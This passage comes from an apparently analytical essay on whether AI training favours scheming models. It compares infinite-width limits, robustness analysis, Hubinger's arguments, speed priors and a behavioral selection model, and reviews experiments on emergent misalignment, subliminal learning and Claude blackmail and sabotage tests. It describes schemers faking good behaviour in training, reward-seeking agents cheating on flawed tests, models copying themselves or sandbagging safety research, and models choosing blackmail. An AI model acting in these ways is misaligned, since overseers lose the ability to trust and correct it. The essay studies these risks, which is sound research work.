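| Change in a typical unit's activity | Shrinks like 1/√n | Doesn't shrink |
| How training works | Fixed kernel | Features change along with the output |
| Pretraining, if engineers replace the last layer | Makes no difference | Can help |
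| Trained networks from different random starts | Differ | Compute the same function |

Yang and Hu prove that, within a broad family of scalings, every limit in which training is stable and has any effect is either a kernel limit or a feature-learning limit. The default settings of common software lead to a kernel limit if we reduce the step size enough to keep a very wide network stable. Networks in that limit don't learn features, but finite networks with the same settings do, so the limit is misleading about them.

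The bottom row of the table matters most for Bayesian sampling. In a feature-learning limit, the trained function depends on the data, their order and the training settings, but not on the random starting weights. Yang and Hu describe this as "incompatible with any Bayesian perspective" because it leaves no distribution of functions to sample from.

### Comparing finite and infinite networks

In *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020) made the most thorough early comparison of finite networks with their kernel limits. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and trained the finite networks in a basic way, with small steps and no penalty on the weights. The fully connected networks had three layers of 2,048 units. The convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, had eight layers of 512 filters. Some convolutional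 networks also used pooling, which averages each filter's responses over the image.

| Share of new images right | One finite network | Average of 64 finite networks | Infinite, Bayesian | Infinite, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 47.8% | 58% | 58.6% | 58.1% |
| Convolutional, no pooling | 56.7% | 67% | 66.7% | 66.6% |
| Convolutional, with pooling | 80.3% | 84% | 78.0% | 77.0% |

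The two infinite versions always performed similarly, as the theory suggests. Without pooling, they did much better than a single finite network, but the average of many finite networks did about as well as they did. Most of the difference therefore came from the randomness of individual networks. With pooling, even a single finite network did better than the infinite versions, which randomness can't explain.

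Ordinary training practices also made networks perform differently from the kernels. For one version of the convolutional network without pooling, combining a penalty on large weights with early stopping raised accuracy from 60.7% to 75.9%, far above the accuracy of either kernel. Engineers use such methods routinely, so a result about the kernel limit may describe training that they avoid.

The feature-learning limit is a better guide to networks of realistic width. In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) trained networks of many widths under a feature-learning scaling to find when further widening made little difference. On CIFAR-5m, a set of five million small images, a width of about 128 was enough for a full pass through the data. On ImageNet, a harder set of photographs, about 512 was nearly enough for four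 passes. Language models trained on Wikipedia text needed about 4,000, compared with the width of 12,288 in GPT-3, a language model from 2020.

Wide enough networks had similar average performance, gave similar predictions for individual test examples, and had similar distributions of internal activities. Before training, the activities in the image networks followed a bell curve. After training they clearly didn't, but their distribution was still nearly the same at every large width. The kernel limit describes only the distribution before training.

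The agreement between narrower and wider networks weakened as training continued, and did so sooner on harder tasks. Averaging many narrow networks didn't reproduce one wide network, so the difference wasn't only noise. When the networks saw the same data many times, their performance on the training set never converged as width increased. Vyas and colleagues had no infinitely wide network to compare against, so they used the widest one they had trained. They caution that they held the length of training fixed as width grew, whereas developers usually train bigger models on more data.

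Two recent papers suggest caution in applying these results to finite networks. *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (2026) reports that the feature-learning limit with a fixed amount of training describes wide networks well on simple tasks such as CIFAR-10, but overestimates performance when the dataset is large relative to the model. *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026) finds that Bayesian networks whose width is comparable to the number of training examples can perform very differently from infinitely wide ones. In fully connected networks, the main correction is to multiply the kernel by a number, while convolutional networks need a more substantial correction. The paper suggests that the ratio of examples to width may matter more than which of the two scalings we choose.

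The ratio of training data to width is zero in the usual limit, because the data stay fixed while the width goes to infinity. The fully connected networks of Lee and colleagues had about 22 training images per unit of width. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens, or roughly 24 million per unit of width.

Norton's two answers can differ here. *Microscopic and collective signatures of feature learning in neural networks* (2025) measures how far apart a network's internal descriptions of different categories are. In an infinitely wide network with a fixed amount of data, training doesn't change this distance. If the data grow in proportion to the width, training does change it, and the change doesn't shrink to zero as the network gets wider. The infinite network with fixed data is then a poor guide to these networks, much as the cylinder is to the ellipsoid. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026),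 in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, are optimistic about such limits and compare them to the infinite systems of physics, but also want theorists to be explicit about where a theory stops working.

### What carries over to goals

The Gaussian-process limit describes which functions random networks compute before training, and real layers are often wide enough that conclusions about those functions may carry over. Drawing conclusions about what a trained network represents requires a limit in which training changes representations and the amounts of data and training are realistic.

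Even before training, the limit is reliable only for fairly common outcomes. Suppose we flip 1,000 coins. A bell curve gives almost exactly the right probability of getting between 480 and 520 heads, about 80%, but it overestimates the probability of 1,000 heads by a factor of about 10^82. The central limit theorem guarantees a small absolute error, which can still be enormous relative to a tiny probability. The argument for scheming involves comparing probabilities such as 2^(−50) and 2^(−300), so a Gaussian process might rank two such rare functions wrongly even if it describes typical random networks well.

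The bigger difficulty is that Hubinger's argument depends on properties of both kinds of limit. It assumes that training draws networks from a prior, and the kernel limit comes closest to making that true. It also assumes that training gives the network a detailed understanding of its designers, which an aligned network's goal can point to. Training can't produce this understanding in the kernel limit, because the features stay as they were in the random network. The network's behavior in a new situation depends only on its random starting function and the corrections that training spreads according to a fixed measure of similarity.

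In a feature-learning limit the concepts can form, but the outcome no longer depends on the random starting weights. If the data, its order and the settings were the same, either every run would produce a schemer or none would. This resembles Hubinger's case of low path dependence, but the limit doesn't imply that the runs end at the solution with the shortest description. The 100 BERT runs described earlier don't test this prediction, because they differed in the order of the examples as well as in some of their starting weights.

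Bayesian networks do learn features when their training data grow with their width, so someone could try to keep both assumptions by using them. This would require a new justification for matching gradient descent to Bayesian sampling, because the original derivation relied on a fixed kernel.

These restrictions apply equally to reassuring arguments. Belrose's proposal to start from the functions that random networks compute could make good use of the Gaussian-process limit. But showing that random networks almost never behave like schemers wouldn't show the same about trained networks, because random networks almost never behave like competent language models either.

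The kernel picture might be more useful for fine-tuning, the last stage of training. If fine-tuning changes a pretrained model only slightly, its features may stay nearly fixed, and training would then favour whichever goals those features make easy to express. Jacot and colleagues' theorem wouldn't establish this, since it assumes random starting weights. *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (2025) analyses a limit in which features can change during both pretraining and later training, and describes the result with kernels that compare features at different times. Researchers could similarly compare a real model's features before and after fine-tuning. If the features that represent its designers' wishes changed substantially, a fixed kernel would be the wrong model for fine-tuning too.

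## Comparing models that rest on different assumptions

Random sampling, the simplicity prior and infinite width each misdescribe real training in ways that could affect whether it produces schemers, and nobody knows how to write down a model without these faults. Since all the available models are false, researchers can use robustness analysis to check whether models that are false in different ways lead to the same conclusion.

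Hubinger's talk appears to pass this test, since its arguments assuming high and low path dependence both lead to the conclusion that training will probably produce a schemer. But their agreement is weak evidence if the two arguments are similar.

### An example from ecology

The biologist Richard Levins defended the method in 1966 with the slogan "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Michael Weisberg's *Robustness Analysis* (2006) gave it a more definite form, which Harris (2021) sets out in *The epistemic value of independent lies*. The usual illustration is a model of predators and prey, in which the number of prey V and the number of predators P change at the rates

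dV/dt = rV − aVP

dP/dt = abVP − mP

Here r is the growth rate of the prey, m is the death rate of the predators, a measures how easily predators catch prey, and b is the number of new predators per prey caught. The populations rise and fall in cycles, but on average there are m/(ab) prey and r/a predators.

Now suppose someone spreads a poison that kills both species at the same rate. This lowers r and raises m, so the model predicts fewer predators but more prey. With r = 1, m = 0.5, a = 0.02 and b = 0.25, the model predicts an average of 100 prey and 50 predators. A poison that kills at a rate of 0.1 changes this to 120 prey and 45 predators.

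The model falsely assumes that prey never run out of food. If we add a food supply that can support at most 500 prey, the poison changes the balance from 100 prey and 40 predators to 120 and 33. The numbers differ, but the poison still helps the prey and hurts the predators. The analysis then goes like this:

1. Gather several models of the same thing. Here, one has unlimited food and one has limited food.
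2. Find a result they share. The poison increases the prey and reduces the predators.
3. Find a structure they share. More predators mean fewer prey, and more prey mean more predators.
4. State a conditional. If a system has this structure, then, other things being equal, a general poison will increase the prey and reduce the predators.

Weisberg's procedure also includes a search for conditions under which the conditional fails. For example, a poison that kills only prey would leave the prey's average at 100 in the first model, because it doesn't change m.

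The conditional doesn't tell us whether a particular sea has this structure. Biologists have to find that out by studying the sea.

### Whether agreement is evidence

In 1993 Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected that agreement between false models doesn't show that their common result is true. If we knew that one of the models was true, we would know that the result was true, even without knowing which model it was. But if all the models are false, the result can be false too. Bycroft (2010) argues in *Going Outside the Model* that Orzack and Sober's main concern was how anyone could ensure that the models are independent.

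Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova argued in 2011 that models of the same thing usually share many assumptions, any of which might be responsible for a result they agree on. In one of their examples, a model of how forests change, the modeler checked that the results didn't depend on dead trees being replaced immediately, but left other false assumptions in place. They concluded that robustness analysis can suggest hypotheses but can't confirm them unless we can remove every false assumption.

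Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012) reply in *Robustness analysis disclaimer* that no model could meet that standard. They defend a more limited claim, that agreement between models shows a result doesn't depend on the particular assumption the modellers varied. For example, economists have models in which industries cluster together when transport is cheap. Some assume that transport costs rise linearly with distance, while others assume that part of the cargo "melts" on the way, like an iceberg. Both assumptions are false, but the industries cluster under either one, so the clustering doesn't depend on which is used.

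Kuorikoski and colleagues share part of the worry about common assumptions. They write that no amount of robustness analysis will help if everyone in a field relies on the same unquestioned core. They hope that competition helps, since researchers have a motive to show that a rival's result is fragile.

Harris doubts that agreement between models works like agreement between instruments. If several bathroom scales from different manufacturers all show 300 pounds, the best explanation is that the person weighs 300 pounds, because that weight causes the readings. A fact about the world doesn't cause a model's conclusion in this way. Models are also rarely independent. Once we know one model's result, we should expect others with the same core assumptions to give it too, so their agreement is weaker evidence.

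Dethier, in *The Unity of Robustness*, replies that the same rules of probability apply whether the evidence comes from models or from instruments. Experiments can also share a faulty part, and models with incompatible assumptions can both be reliable. Newton's physics and general relativity contradict each other, yet both predict eclipses very accurately. Dethier grants that agreement between models will often be weaker evidence in practice, partly because people tend to build many different models of things they don't understand well. Neural network training is itself poorly understood, and people have built many different models of it.

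A more recent defence, Lehtinen's *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness* (2026), examines what a modeller learns from each new derivation. Suppose a result follows from a core assumption C and an extra assumption A, and someone then derives it from C without A. This shows that A wasn't necessary, so we can be more confident that C is responsible. We learn something only if we previously thought A might matter, so deriving the poison result for prey of a different colour would teach us nothing.

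Critics have objected that an ideal reasoner would learn nothing from a derivation, because it is a truth of logic and an ideal reasoner already knows all such truths. Lehtinen answers that real modellers aren't ideal reasoners and do learn from derivations. This seems right, but Lehtinen also accepts that a false assumption shared by all the models could still be responsible for the result. Robustness can therefore raise a conclusion's probability and still leave it low.

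### What a second model adds

Suppose we give a conclusion a 20% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 4. Each model yields the conclusion 80% of the time if it is true and 40% of the time if it is false, so a model is twice as likely to yield it if it is true. If one model yields the conclusion, the odds double to 2 to 4, or a 33% chance. If a second, independent model also yields it, the odds double again to 4 to 4, or a 50% chance.

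If the second model shares all the errors of the first, it always gives the same answer. Its agreement was certain in advance, and the probability stays at 33%. Dethier uses a general formula that covers both cases. If H is the conclusion and E₁ and E₂ are the models' answers, the two answers together multiply the odds by

[P(E₁|H) / P(E₁|not H)] × [P(E₂|H) / P(E₂|not H)] × [S(H) / S(not H)]

S measures how much more often the two answers occur together than they would if independent. For independent models, S is 1 whether or not H is true, and the odds rise by a factor of 2 × 2 × 1 = 4. For models that share all their errors, S is 1/0.8 = 1.25 if H is true and 1/0.4 = 2.5 if it is false. The last factor is then 1.25/2.5 = 0.5, and the odds rise by a factor of only 2 × 2 × 0.5 = 2.

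Most real cases are somewhere between these extremes. The last column of the table assumes a 10% chance that some shared flaw makes every model yield the conclusion, whether or not it is true. It assumes the models are otherwise independent.

| Models that all agree | Independent | All errors shared | 10% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 31% |
| 2 | 50% | 33% | 41% |
| 4 | 80% | 33% | 49% |
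| 10 | 99.6% | 33% | 33% |
| 20 | 99.9996% | 33% | 22% |

When models might share a flaw, more agreement among them eventually makes their conclusion less likely to be true. Twenty independent models that are each right 80% of the time would rarely all agree, so if they do, a shared flaw becomes the best explanation. Unanimity among many rough models of training is therefore a reason to look for an assumption they share.

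### Hubinger's argument for high path dependence

Hubinger's argument for high path dependence, sketched earlier, doesn't use random sampling or description length. It follows a network through training and asks which change would improve its performance fastest at each stage:

1. Early in training, the network picks up rough goals that go along with good performance, like the video game agent's habit of going right. It also begins to learn how the world works.
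2. Gradient descent improves both the goals and the knowledge, with diminishing returns to each. On difficult tasks, most of the early gains come from knowledge.
3. The network therefore learns what its designers want, and that it is in training, while its goals are still rough. It now knows more about the objective than it uses.
4. Gradient descent could fix this by replacing the rough goals with a pointer to the objective. But the pointer may at first pick out something slightly different, and each such mistake takes further training to correct.
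5. Or it could extend the rough goals into the distant future. The network then works out that it should behave well for now, and immediately begins to use everything it knows about the objective.
6. From then on, the network would perform equally well with any long-term goal, so training has almost no reason to change the one it has.

A network that has the full objective as its own goal would have to perfect that goal before step 3. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger thinks this order is very unlikely for a complex objective, though it might happen for a simple one such as predicting text. To support step 2, he points out that developers use far more computation for pretraining, which mostly teaches a model about the world, than for fine-tuning.

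The earlier duckling example shows why step 5 might beat step 4. A duckling that follows a person because it saw that person first would keep doing so even after learning that its trainers want it to follow its mother. A scheming duckling would switch to its mother at once, because it wants to please the trainers for its own reasons.

The weakest step is probably the fifth. Hubinger treats it as a short and simple change with an immediate reward. But a network whose concern for coins extends only ten minutes past the end of the game may have no reason to play any better. If performance improves only once the goal extends far beyond training, gradient descent has no gradual improvement to follow, as with the parities discussed earlier. Hubinger describes how a pointer could take over gradually, by competing with the older goals for influence over the network's actions. The argument needs a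 similar account of how a goal becomes long-term.

### What the two arguments share

Put next to each other, the arguments differ mainly in how they measure difficulty.

| | High path dependence | Low path dependence |
|---|---|---|
| What favours one network over another | How quickly each change improves performance | How short its description is |
| Why the pointer network loses | Its pointer needs many corrections | Its pointer needs many bits |
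| Why the schemer wins | One change to its existing goals is enough | Any short long-term goal is enough |
| The goal is a separable part | Assumed | Assumed |
| The network fully understands the objective | Assumed | Assumed |
| Training continues to perfect performance | Assumed | Assumed |

Following Weisberg's steps, we find that the models jointly support a conditional conclusion. Other things being equal, training favours a schemer if the network has a separable goal, fully understands the objective and trains until it performs perfectly, and if it is harder to point to the objective than to want something else in the long term.

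This agreement has some value because it shows that Hubinger's conclusion doesn't depend on random sampling or on the rule that each extra bit halves a network's probability. Someone who rejects the conclusion only because real training doesn't work that way still has to answer the argument from high path dependence.

But the arguments also share their most important premise, that a good pointer is hard to specify. If an aligned network could reuse the reference to the objective that a schemer needs anyway, as in the objection discussed earlier, the pointer might take few bits to specify and gradient descent might need few steps to connect it. One mistake about pointers could undermine both arguments, so they are closer to the 33% case than to the 50% case.

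The two worlds are also extremes. Hubinger says there is a continuum between them and suggests interpolating. That may be reasonable, but a conclusion that holds at both extremes may not hold between them. With moderate path dependence, for instance, an early aligned goal might survive until a preference for simplicity no longer favours any change.

### When computation has a cost

A bias towards fast computation would make schemers less likely because they do extra reasoning, but Hubinger expects this bias to weaken. His evidence is double descent, a pattern that appears when researchers train larger networks on the same data. The error on new examples first falls, then rises to a peak at about the size where the network can just fit the training data, and then falls again. Choosing the smallest network that fits the data would therefore give roughly the worst performance on new examples.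 He concludes that real-world data favour simple solutions over fast ones.

This evidence is less direct than it looks, because the smallest network that fits the data is short of weights as well as computation, and we can't tell from double descent which shortage makes it perform badly. Hubinger also mentions a milder penalty on the average computation per input. This might discourage scheming on easy inputs, where the extra reasoning would noticeably increase the computation, but not on hard ones that need long reasoning anyway.

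Real training could also favour a mixture of speed and simplicity. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) compares three kinds of program:

- An honest program stores a description of the objective and pursues it.
- A fast deceptive program stores the same description and a secret goal, and checks each time whether it is still in training.
- A simple deceptive program stores only the secret goal and works out each time what the objective is and why it should pursue it.

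The fast deceptive program loses to the honest one because it is both longer and slower. The simple deceptive program is shorter but slower, so the outcome depends on whether storing a fact takes more resources than working it out again. The essay argues that storing usually takes fewer, because working something out involves considering many wrong answers. It compares this to chess programs, where storing rules of thumb improved over a few years helps as much as an exponential increase in computing power.

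Suppose that the schemer saves 250 bits, as in the earlier example, but needs 1,000 extra steps of computation. A penalty of one bit per step would leave it 750 bits worse off overall, while a penalty of a tenth of a bit would leave it 150 bits better off. The break-even point is a quarter of a bit per step, and nobody has measured the real penalty.

The result also depends on the form of the penalty. Suppose the penalty is one bit each time the running time doubles, which is the rule we applied earlier to simulated universes. A schemer that takes twice as long as an honest program is then penalized only one bit more, so the prior still favours it by 249 bits. A mixed prior therefore disfavours scheming only for some ways of mixing.

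A real network's fixed size limits how much computation it can use but doesn't penalize computation within that limit, so the essay suggests giving a network very little computation at first and adding more only until it can do the task. The hope is that training finds the honest program before the network has enough computation for the deceptive one. This would work less well for systems that remember things between tasks, because a schemer could do its reasoning once and store the conclusion.

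*Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* gives another reason for caution. With large models and very varied tasks, both speed and simplicity might favour networks that learn how to do each task as they go, which already involves much of the reasoning that a schemer needs. In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, Hubinger allows that some speed prior might prevent scheming.

This disagreement is more useful for robustness analysis than another argument on the same side would have been. The mixed prior keeps the assumptions of separable goals and full understanding, and changing only the penalty on computation can reverse the conclusion. A commenter on the essay objected to the assumption of separable goals, because nobody knows how to train a general planner into which different goals can be inserted. The case against scheming therefore depends on the same assumption that makes Hubinger's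 arguments hardest to apply to real networks.

### A model based on selection

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, propose a model that starts instead from what training rewards. A "cognitive pattern" is any computation in the network that affects its actions, from a habit of closing brackets in computer code to a wish for power. Training strengthens the patterns that lead to rewarded actions. To predict which patterns will end up in control, we ask what actions each would lead to and how much those actions would increase its influence over the deployed system.

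Suppose that a coding agent earns reward by passing automated tests, and that some of the tests contain mistakes. An agent that wants only to write correct code will fail the mistaken tests, so it won't earn the highest possible reward. Three other kinds of motivation could:

- Fitness-seekers want reward, or something closely tied to it, such as influence over the deployed system.
- Schemers want something that influence would help them get later.
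- Kludges are mixtures of narrower motives that together produce the rewarded behaviour, perhaps one for each kind of task.

The model treats a network's "motivations" as descriptions that help us predict its behaviour. These can differ between situations, and the network doesn't need to have a separable goal. Mallen and Shlegeris mention an experimental network that cheated on coding tasks but behaved well in ordinary conversation. The model also doesn't assume that training reaches perfect performance. Many current systems probably finish training without discovering some ways to cheat, so they stay closer to what pretraining produced.

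Part of Hubinger's conclusion remains. Selecting for good behaviour won't reliably remove a competent schemer, because the schemer can behave as well in training as any other network. This is true even if developers grade each step of the network's work instead of the final result, because a schemer will aim for whatever they grade.

The claim that training favours schemers doesn't hold once fitness-seekers are considered, because they can do just as well. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as a simple goal that doesn't require extra reasoning about how to achieve something else, which might give it an advantage in speed without making it much less simple. Hubinger's talk gives two reasons to discount reward-seeking. Reward may be complicated to specify in terms of the things a network knows about, and sufficiently varied training would separate reward from what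 the designers want. The second reason assumes that training corrects every mistake. If the rewards contain mistakes that nobody notices, a network that seeks reward has an advantage over one that does what its designers intended.

Schemers could also do slightly worse than the model's simplest version implies, because developers might catch them trying to copy themselves to another computer, holding back on safety research, or mistaking a test for a real opportunity to take power. But developers might also test a network by offering it high reward for doing something harmful. A network that wants reward will accept and reveal itself, while a schemer that hopes to be deployed has a reason to refuse. Such tests could therefore remove some of the schemer's competitors and leave the schemer in place.

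Mallen and Shlegeris don't derive a probability of scheming from this. They treat success in training as one influence and put other considerations, including simplicity, speed and the number of possible goals, into a rough prior. When they say that the large number of long-term goals favours scheming, they are relaying the counting argument, so this isn't independent support for Hubinger. The people aren't fully independent either, since Shlegeris both drew the causal diagram behind the new model and supplied Hubinger's analogy with Jesus, Luther and Pascal.

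The model has its own limitations. Mallen and Shlegeris say it won't be much help if early habits stop a network from ever trying certain actions, because later rewards can't strengthen those actions. In *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), Mallen adds that it leaves out how AI systems might change their own motives by reflecting on them, which could be the main influence. It also leaves out most of the effect of ideas that pass between AI systems after deployment.

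### Choosing the next model

In all the models, good behaviour in training is compatible with scheming. They reach this conclusion in different ways, and it doesn't require a simplicity prior, a separable goal or perfect training. The models differ on whether scheming is the most likely outcome. Hubinger's two arguments, which share a premise about pointers, imply that it is. The mixed prior can reverse that conclusion, and the selection model leaves the question open.

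Another prior over programs with separable goals would add little, because we could largely predict its results from those we have. A more useful model would start from a pretrained network that already contains concepts of reward, its designers' wishes and deception. It would let motives vary with the situation, allow for mistakes in the rewards, and stop training at a realistic point. Above all, it would calculate how hard each motive is to reach from the pretrained network, rather than assume that a pointer to the designers' wishes is hard to reach.

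Such a model would be worth building because its prediction could contradict Hubinger's conclusion. Suppose we count his two arguments as one, which puts the probability of that conclusion at 33% with the numbers used earlier. If the new model is independent, the probability rises to 50% if the model also predicts scheming and falls to 14% if it doesn't. Its prediction would depend on how easily a pretrained network acquires each motive, which researchers would have to measure in real training runs.

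## Changing one factor at a time in real training

A model of training includes a few factors that supposedly determine what a network becomes and leaves out the rest. Either choice can be wrong, and experiments can test both. The philosopher James Woodward's account of causation explains how. In his account, one thing causes another if intervening on the first would change the second, provided the intervention affects the second only through the first. A falling barometer usually precedes a storm, but pushing the needle down won't cause one.

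The idealized model includes two factors, the training data and description length. It leaves out the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), the step size and the order of the examples. If the two included factors are the ones that make a difference, in roughly Strevens's sense, then changing the data or the description lengths should change the outcome by about as much as the formula predicts, and changing the omitted factors should hardly affect it.

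Researchers can easily change the data, but nobody can shorten a goal's description while keeping everything else the same. They can change the pretraining, which probably changes how many bits it takes to encode each goal. Or they can choose data that two rules fit equally well and see which one the network learns, although they then usually have to guess which rule is simpler.

### Bad advice that spreads

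Jan Betley and colleagues discovered by accident that a language model fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Training on bad medical advice or risky financial advice has the same effect.

The simplicity prior seems to predict that a network trained on bad medical advice will give harmful answers to other questions too. The network could learn "give harmful answers" or "give harmful answers to medical questions, and otherwise behave well". Both rules fit the training data, but the second includes an exception. If the exception takes 10 extra bits to describe, the prior favours the broad rule by 1,024 to 1.

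Soligo, Turner and colleagues ran the closest test so far of whether language models tend to learn the simpler solution, comparing a general and a narrow solution to the same fine-tuning data. According to *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, they found that the general solution consistently reaches a lower loss on the narrow data. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* reports a related result for one model and one kind of data, where none of 29 step-size schedules gave better behaviour elsewhere with a similar or lower training loss.

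The lower loss complicates the comparison, because training might reach the general solution only because it fits the data better. Simplicity could still be the underlying cause, since training may lower the loss further before it stops if the solution needs only a small change in the weights. Alternatively, the better fit could come from pretraining on text by malicious people, who are often malicious about everything. A pretrained model that shifts towards such writers might then predict bad medical advice more accurately. To separate these explanations, we would have to know how large a change in the weights each solution needs to reach the same loss, and whether the general one keeps its advantage after different pretraining.

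In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) offer a rival explanation that doesn't involve simplicity. They recorded a model's internal activity on 822 test prompts before fine-tuning it and measured how far the activity for each prompt was from the average for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, the model gave more harmful answers to prompts that had been closer to that average. Over 12 combinations of model and training data, the average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the same models without fine-tuning.

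A network that had learned only to "give harmful answers" would not be expected to behave better as the prompts got further away. The result looks more like the kernel picture described earlier, in which corrections spread to similar inputs. The correlation is less impressive than it sounds because Li and colleagues averaged the prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the layer with the strongest relationship, although the relationship held in many other layers too. For three of the four datasets, the closer prompts were also more open-ended, which leaves more room for harmful answers.

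Li and colleagues also varied format, which plays no part in the simplicity argument. They rewrote medical advice as computer code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. The code versions produced about half as much misalignment, on average, as the advice versions. The simplicity argument may still explain this result, since "misbehave in code" is a narrow rule that takes few bits to specify for a model that already distinguishes code from conversation. But nobody had measured those bits beforehand, and without a measurement this explanation could be made to fit any result.

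Li and colleagues compared the directions in which training on different harmful datasets shifted networks' internal activity. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, bad medical and bad financial advice scored 0.77, but bad medical advice and insecure code scored −0.04. If every harmful dataset switched on the same short instruction to be bad, we would expect all these directions to be similar. Removing the insecure-code direction from a network trained on bad medical advice made it behave worse.

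Even the length of the responses can matter. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes misaligned models that a few good examples seemed to realign almost at once. This apparent realignment came largely from a difference in response length. After the researchers corrected for it, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. An experiment that changes both the moral content of the examples and their length can't separate the effects of the two.

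### Adding examples that rule out a rival

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) kept the examples of interest fixed and changed the rest of the data. In one harmless case, they instructed a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. Then they trained a fresh copy of the model, the student, on 5,000 of these lists. Such lists can pass on a trait even though they contain no German, an effect called subliminal learning. But this student never answered in German, whoever was asking.

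Next they added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. These lists had no trace of German, but adding them made the new student answer 72% of ordinary questions from Michael in German. It still answered everyone else in English.

A student that trained on the Michael lists alone for as many steps never used German, so longer training doesn't explain the effect. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from all the prompts, the effect disappeared in all nine settings they tried. It also disappeared when they replaced the ordinary number lists with general instructions.

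The idealized model explains much of this. At least two rules fit the Michael lists: behave like the German-speaking model when continuing numbers, or behave like it for Michael. The first rule doesn't make the student speak German in conversation. The ordinary lists contradict the first rule but not the second, just as a new example ruled out the shortest function in the first section's table. General instructions don't contradict the first rule, so they shouldn't help, and they didn't.

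The amounts are harder to explain. In the formula, one contradicting example eliminates a rule completely, but here the share of German answers kept rising as Clarke and colleagues added more. They propose a different model, in which training adjusts one coefficient for the task and one for the name, with a penalty on large coefficients. The share of the trait that the student shows to Michael in conversation is then

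L = 1 / [1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)]

where n_p is the number of Michael lists, n_c is the number of added examples, and q measures how closely the added tasks match, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent the penalty's resistance to attributing the trait to the task and to the name. With a = 50 and c = 1,500, values that Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration, 5,000 Michael lists give the following:

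| Added examples | q | Predicted share of the trait |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3% |
| 1,000 matching lists | 1 | 37% |
| 100,000 matching lists | 1 | 76% |
| 100,000 unrelated examples | 0 | 3% |

The penalty biases this model towards explanations that need only small changes to the original network, not towards short descriptions. "For Michael" has no more words than "for number lists", but it incurs a larger penalty. The name is a small part of the prompt, so its coefficient has to be larger to produce the same effect.

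It also fails in two places. First, without contrasting examples, the formula limits the trait to about 3% however many Michael lists there are, but one run with a different language model, Gemma, reached 74% with 100,000 of them. Second, the result depends on the optimizer. When Clarke and colleagues trained Gemma with plain SGD instead of AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight, the student never answered Michael in German. In another experiment, training a model on old-fashioned bird names made it answer like someone from the 19th century. Training with SGD still passed on this persona but didn't tie it to the user's name. Neither the regression model nor the simplicity prior includes the optimizer, so this counts against both.

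The effect also occurs outside language models and subliminal learning. A small network that classifies handwritten digits learned to treat a white patch in the corner as a sign of a 7. It applied this to digits that hadn't carried the patch in training mainly after Clarke and colleagues added unpatched examples of the digits that had. The error rate on those other digits, when patched, rose from 9.8% to 60.5%. Adding the same number of examples of the other digits lowered it to 6.2%, so the kind of data mattered, not just the amount.

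A schemer's good behaviour is also conditional, but ordinary training rewards good behaviour throughout, so it provides no contrast from which a model could learn the condition by association. Hubinger's schemer instead works out the condition from a long-term goal, and these experiments didn't test whether training produces such goals.

### Good behaviour that doesn't spread

If training on harmful behavior generalizes broadly because the broad rule is shorter than the narrow one, training on good behavior should generalize broadly too. "Act ethically" is presumably shorter than "act ethically when someone offers you a chance to blackmail an engineer".

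*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) tested Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional scenarios that tempted it to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The model did so 22% of the time on average. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the example responses also discussed ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples brought it to about 1%.

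This success was mostly confined to situations like those in the training data. Training on the scenarios didn't reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. A much less similar dataset, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model only gave advice, worked better. Three million tokens of it improved the original scores as much as 85 million tokens of the closely matched data, and the resulting model also did better on the audits.

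So the simplicity argument is roughly right about the spread of bad medical advice but wrong about the spread of resisted temptation. A defender might say that "ignore the bait" is the simplest rule for the second dataset, since many of the first responses didn't discuss the unethical option. This is plausible, but the defender would again be identifying the simplest rule only after seeing the result.

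Kutasov and colleagues attribute the improvement to teaching reasons as well as actions. Some doubt remains, because the better responses probably differed from the originals in more than their reasons. In the advice data, the most important step was having Claude rewrite each answer to match Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%. Rewriting can change an answer's tone and thoroughness as well as its ethics, so a cleaner experiment would vary the reasons and keep the rest as similar as possible.

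Another of their experiments comes closer to intervening on the prior. They took a base model, which had only been pretrained, and trained it on fictional stories about AIs that behave admirably. The stories didn't involve blackmail or resemble the tests. They then gave this model and a comparison model that hadn't seen the stories the same general conversation training. The model trained on the stories misbehaved significantly less. With a larger collection that combined such stories with documents about the constitution, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In the formula's terms, they changed P(f) and kept the later data S the same, and the outcome moved in the predicted direction.

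The comparison model received none of the extra training, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from the stories' content and how much from extra training of any kind. The result still supports the idea that a pretrained network's existing concepts affect which goals it acquires, but it provides no evidence that those goals follow a rule of halving per bit.

Such improvements may not always carry over. Lindsey (2026), who leads the Anthropic team that studies the internal workings of its models, wrote seven months later in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

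### What the grader rewards

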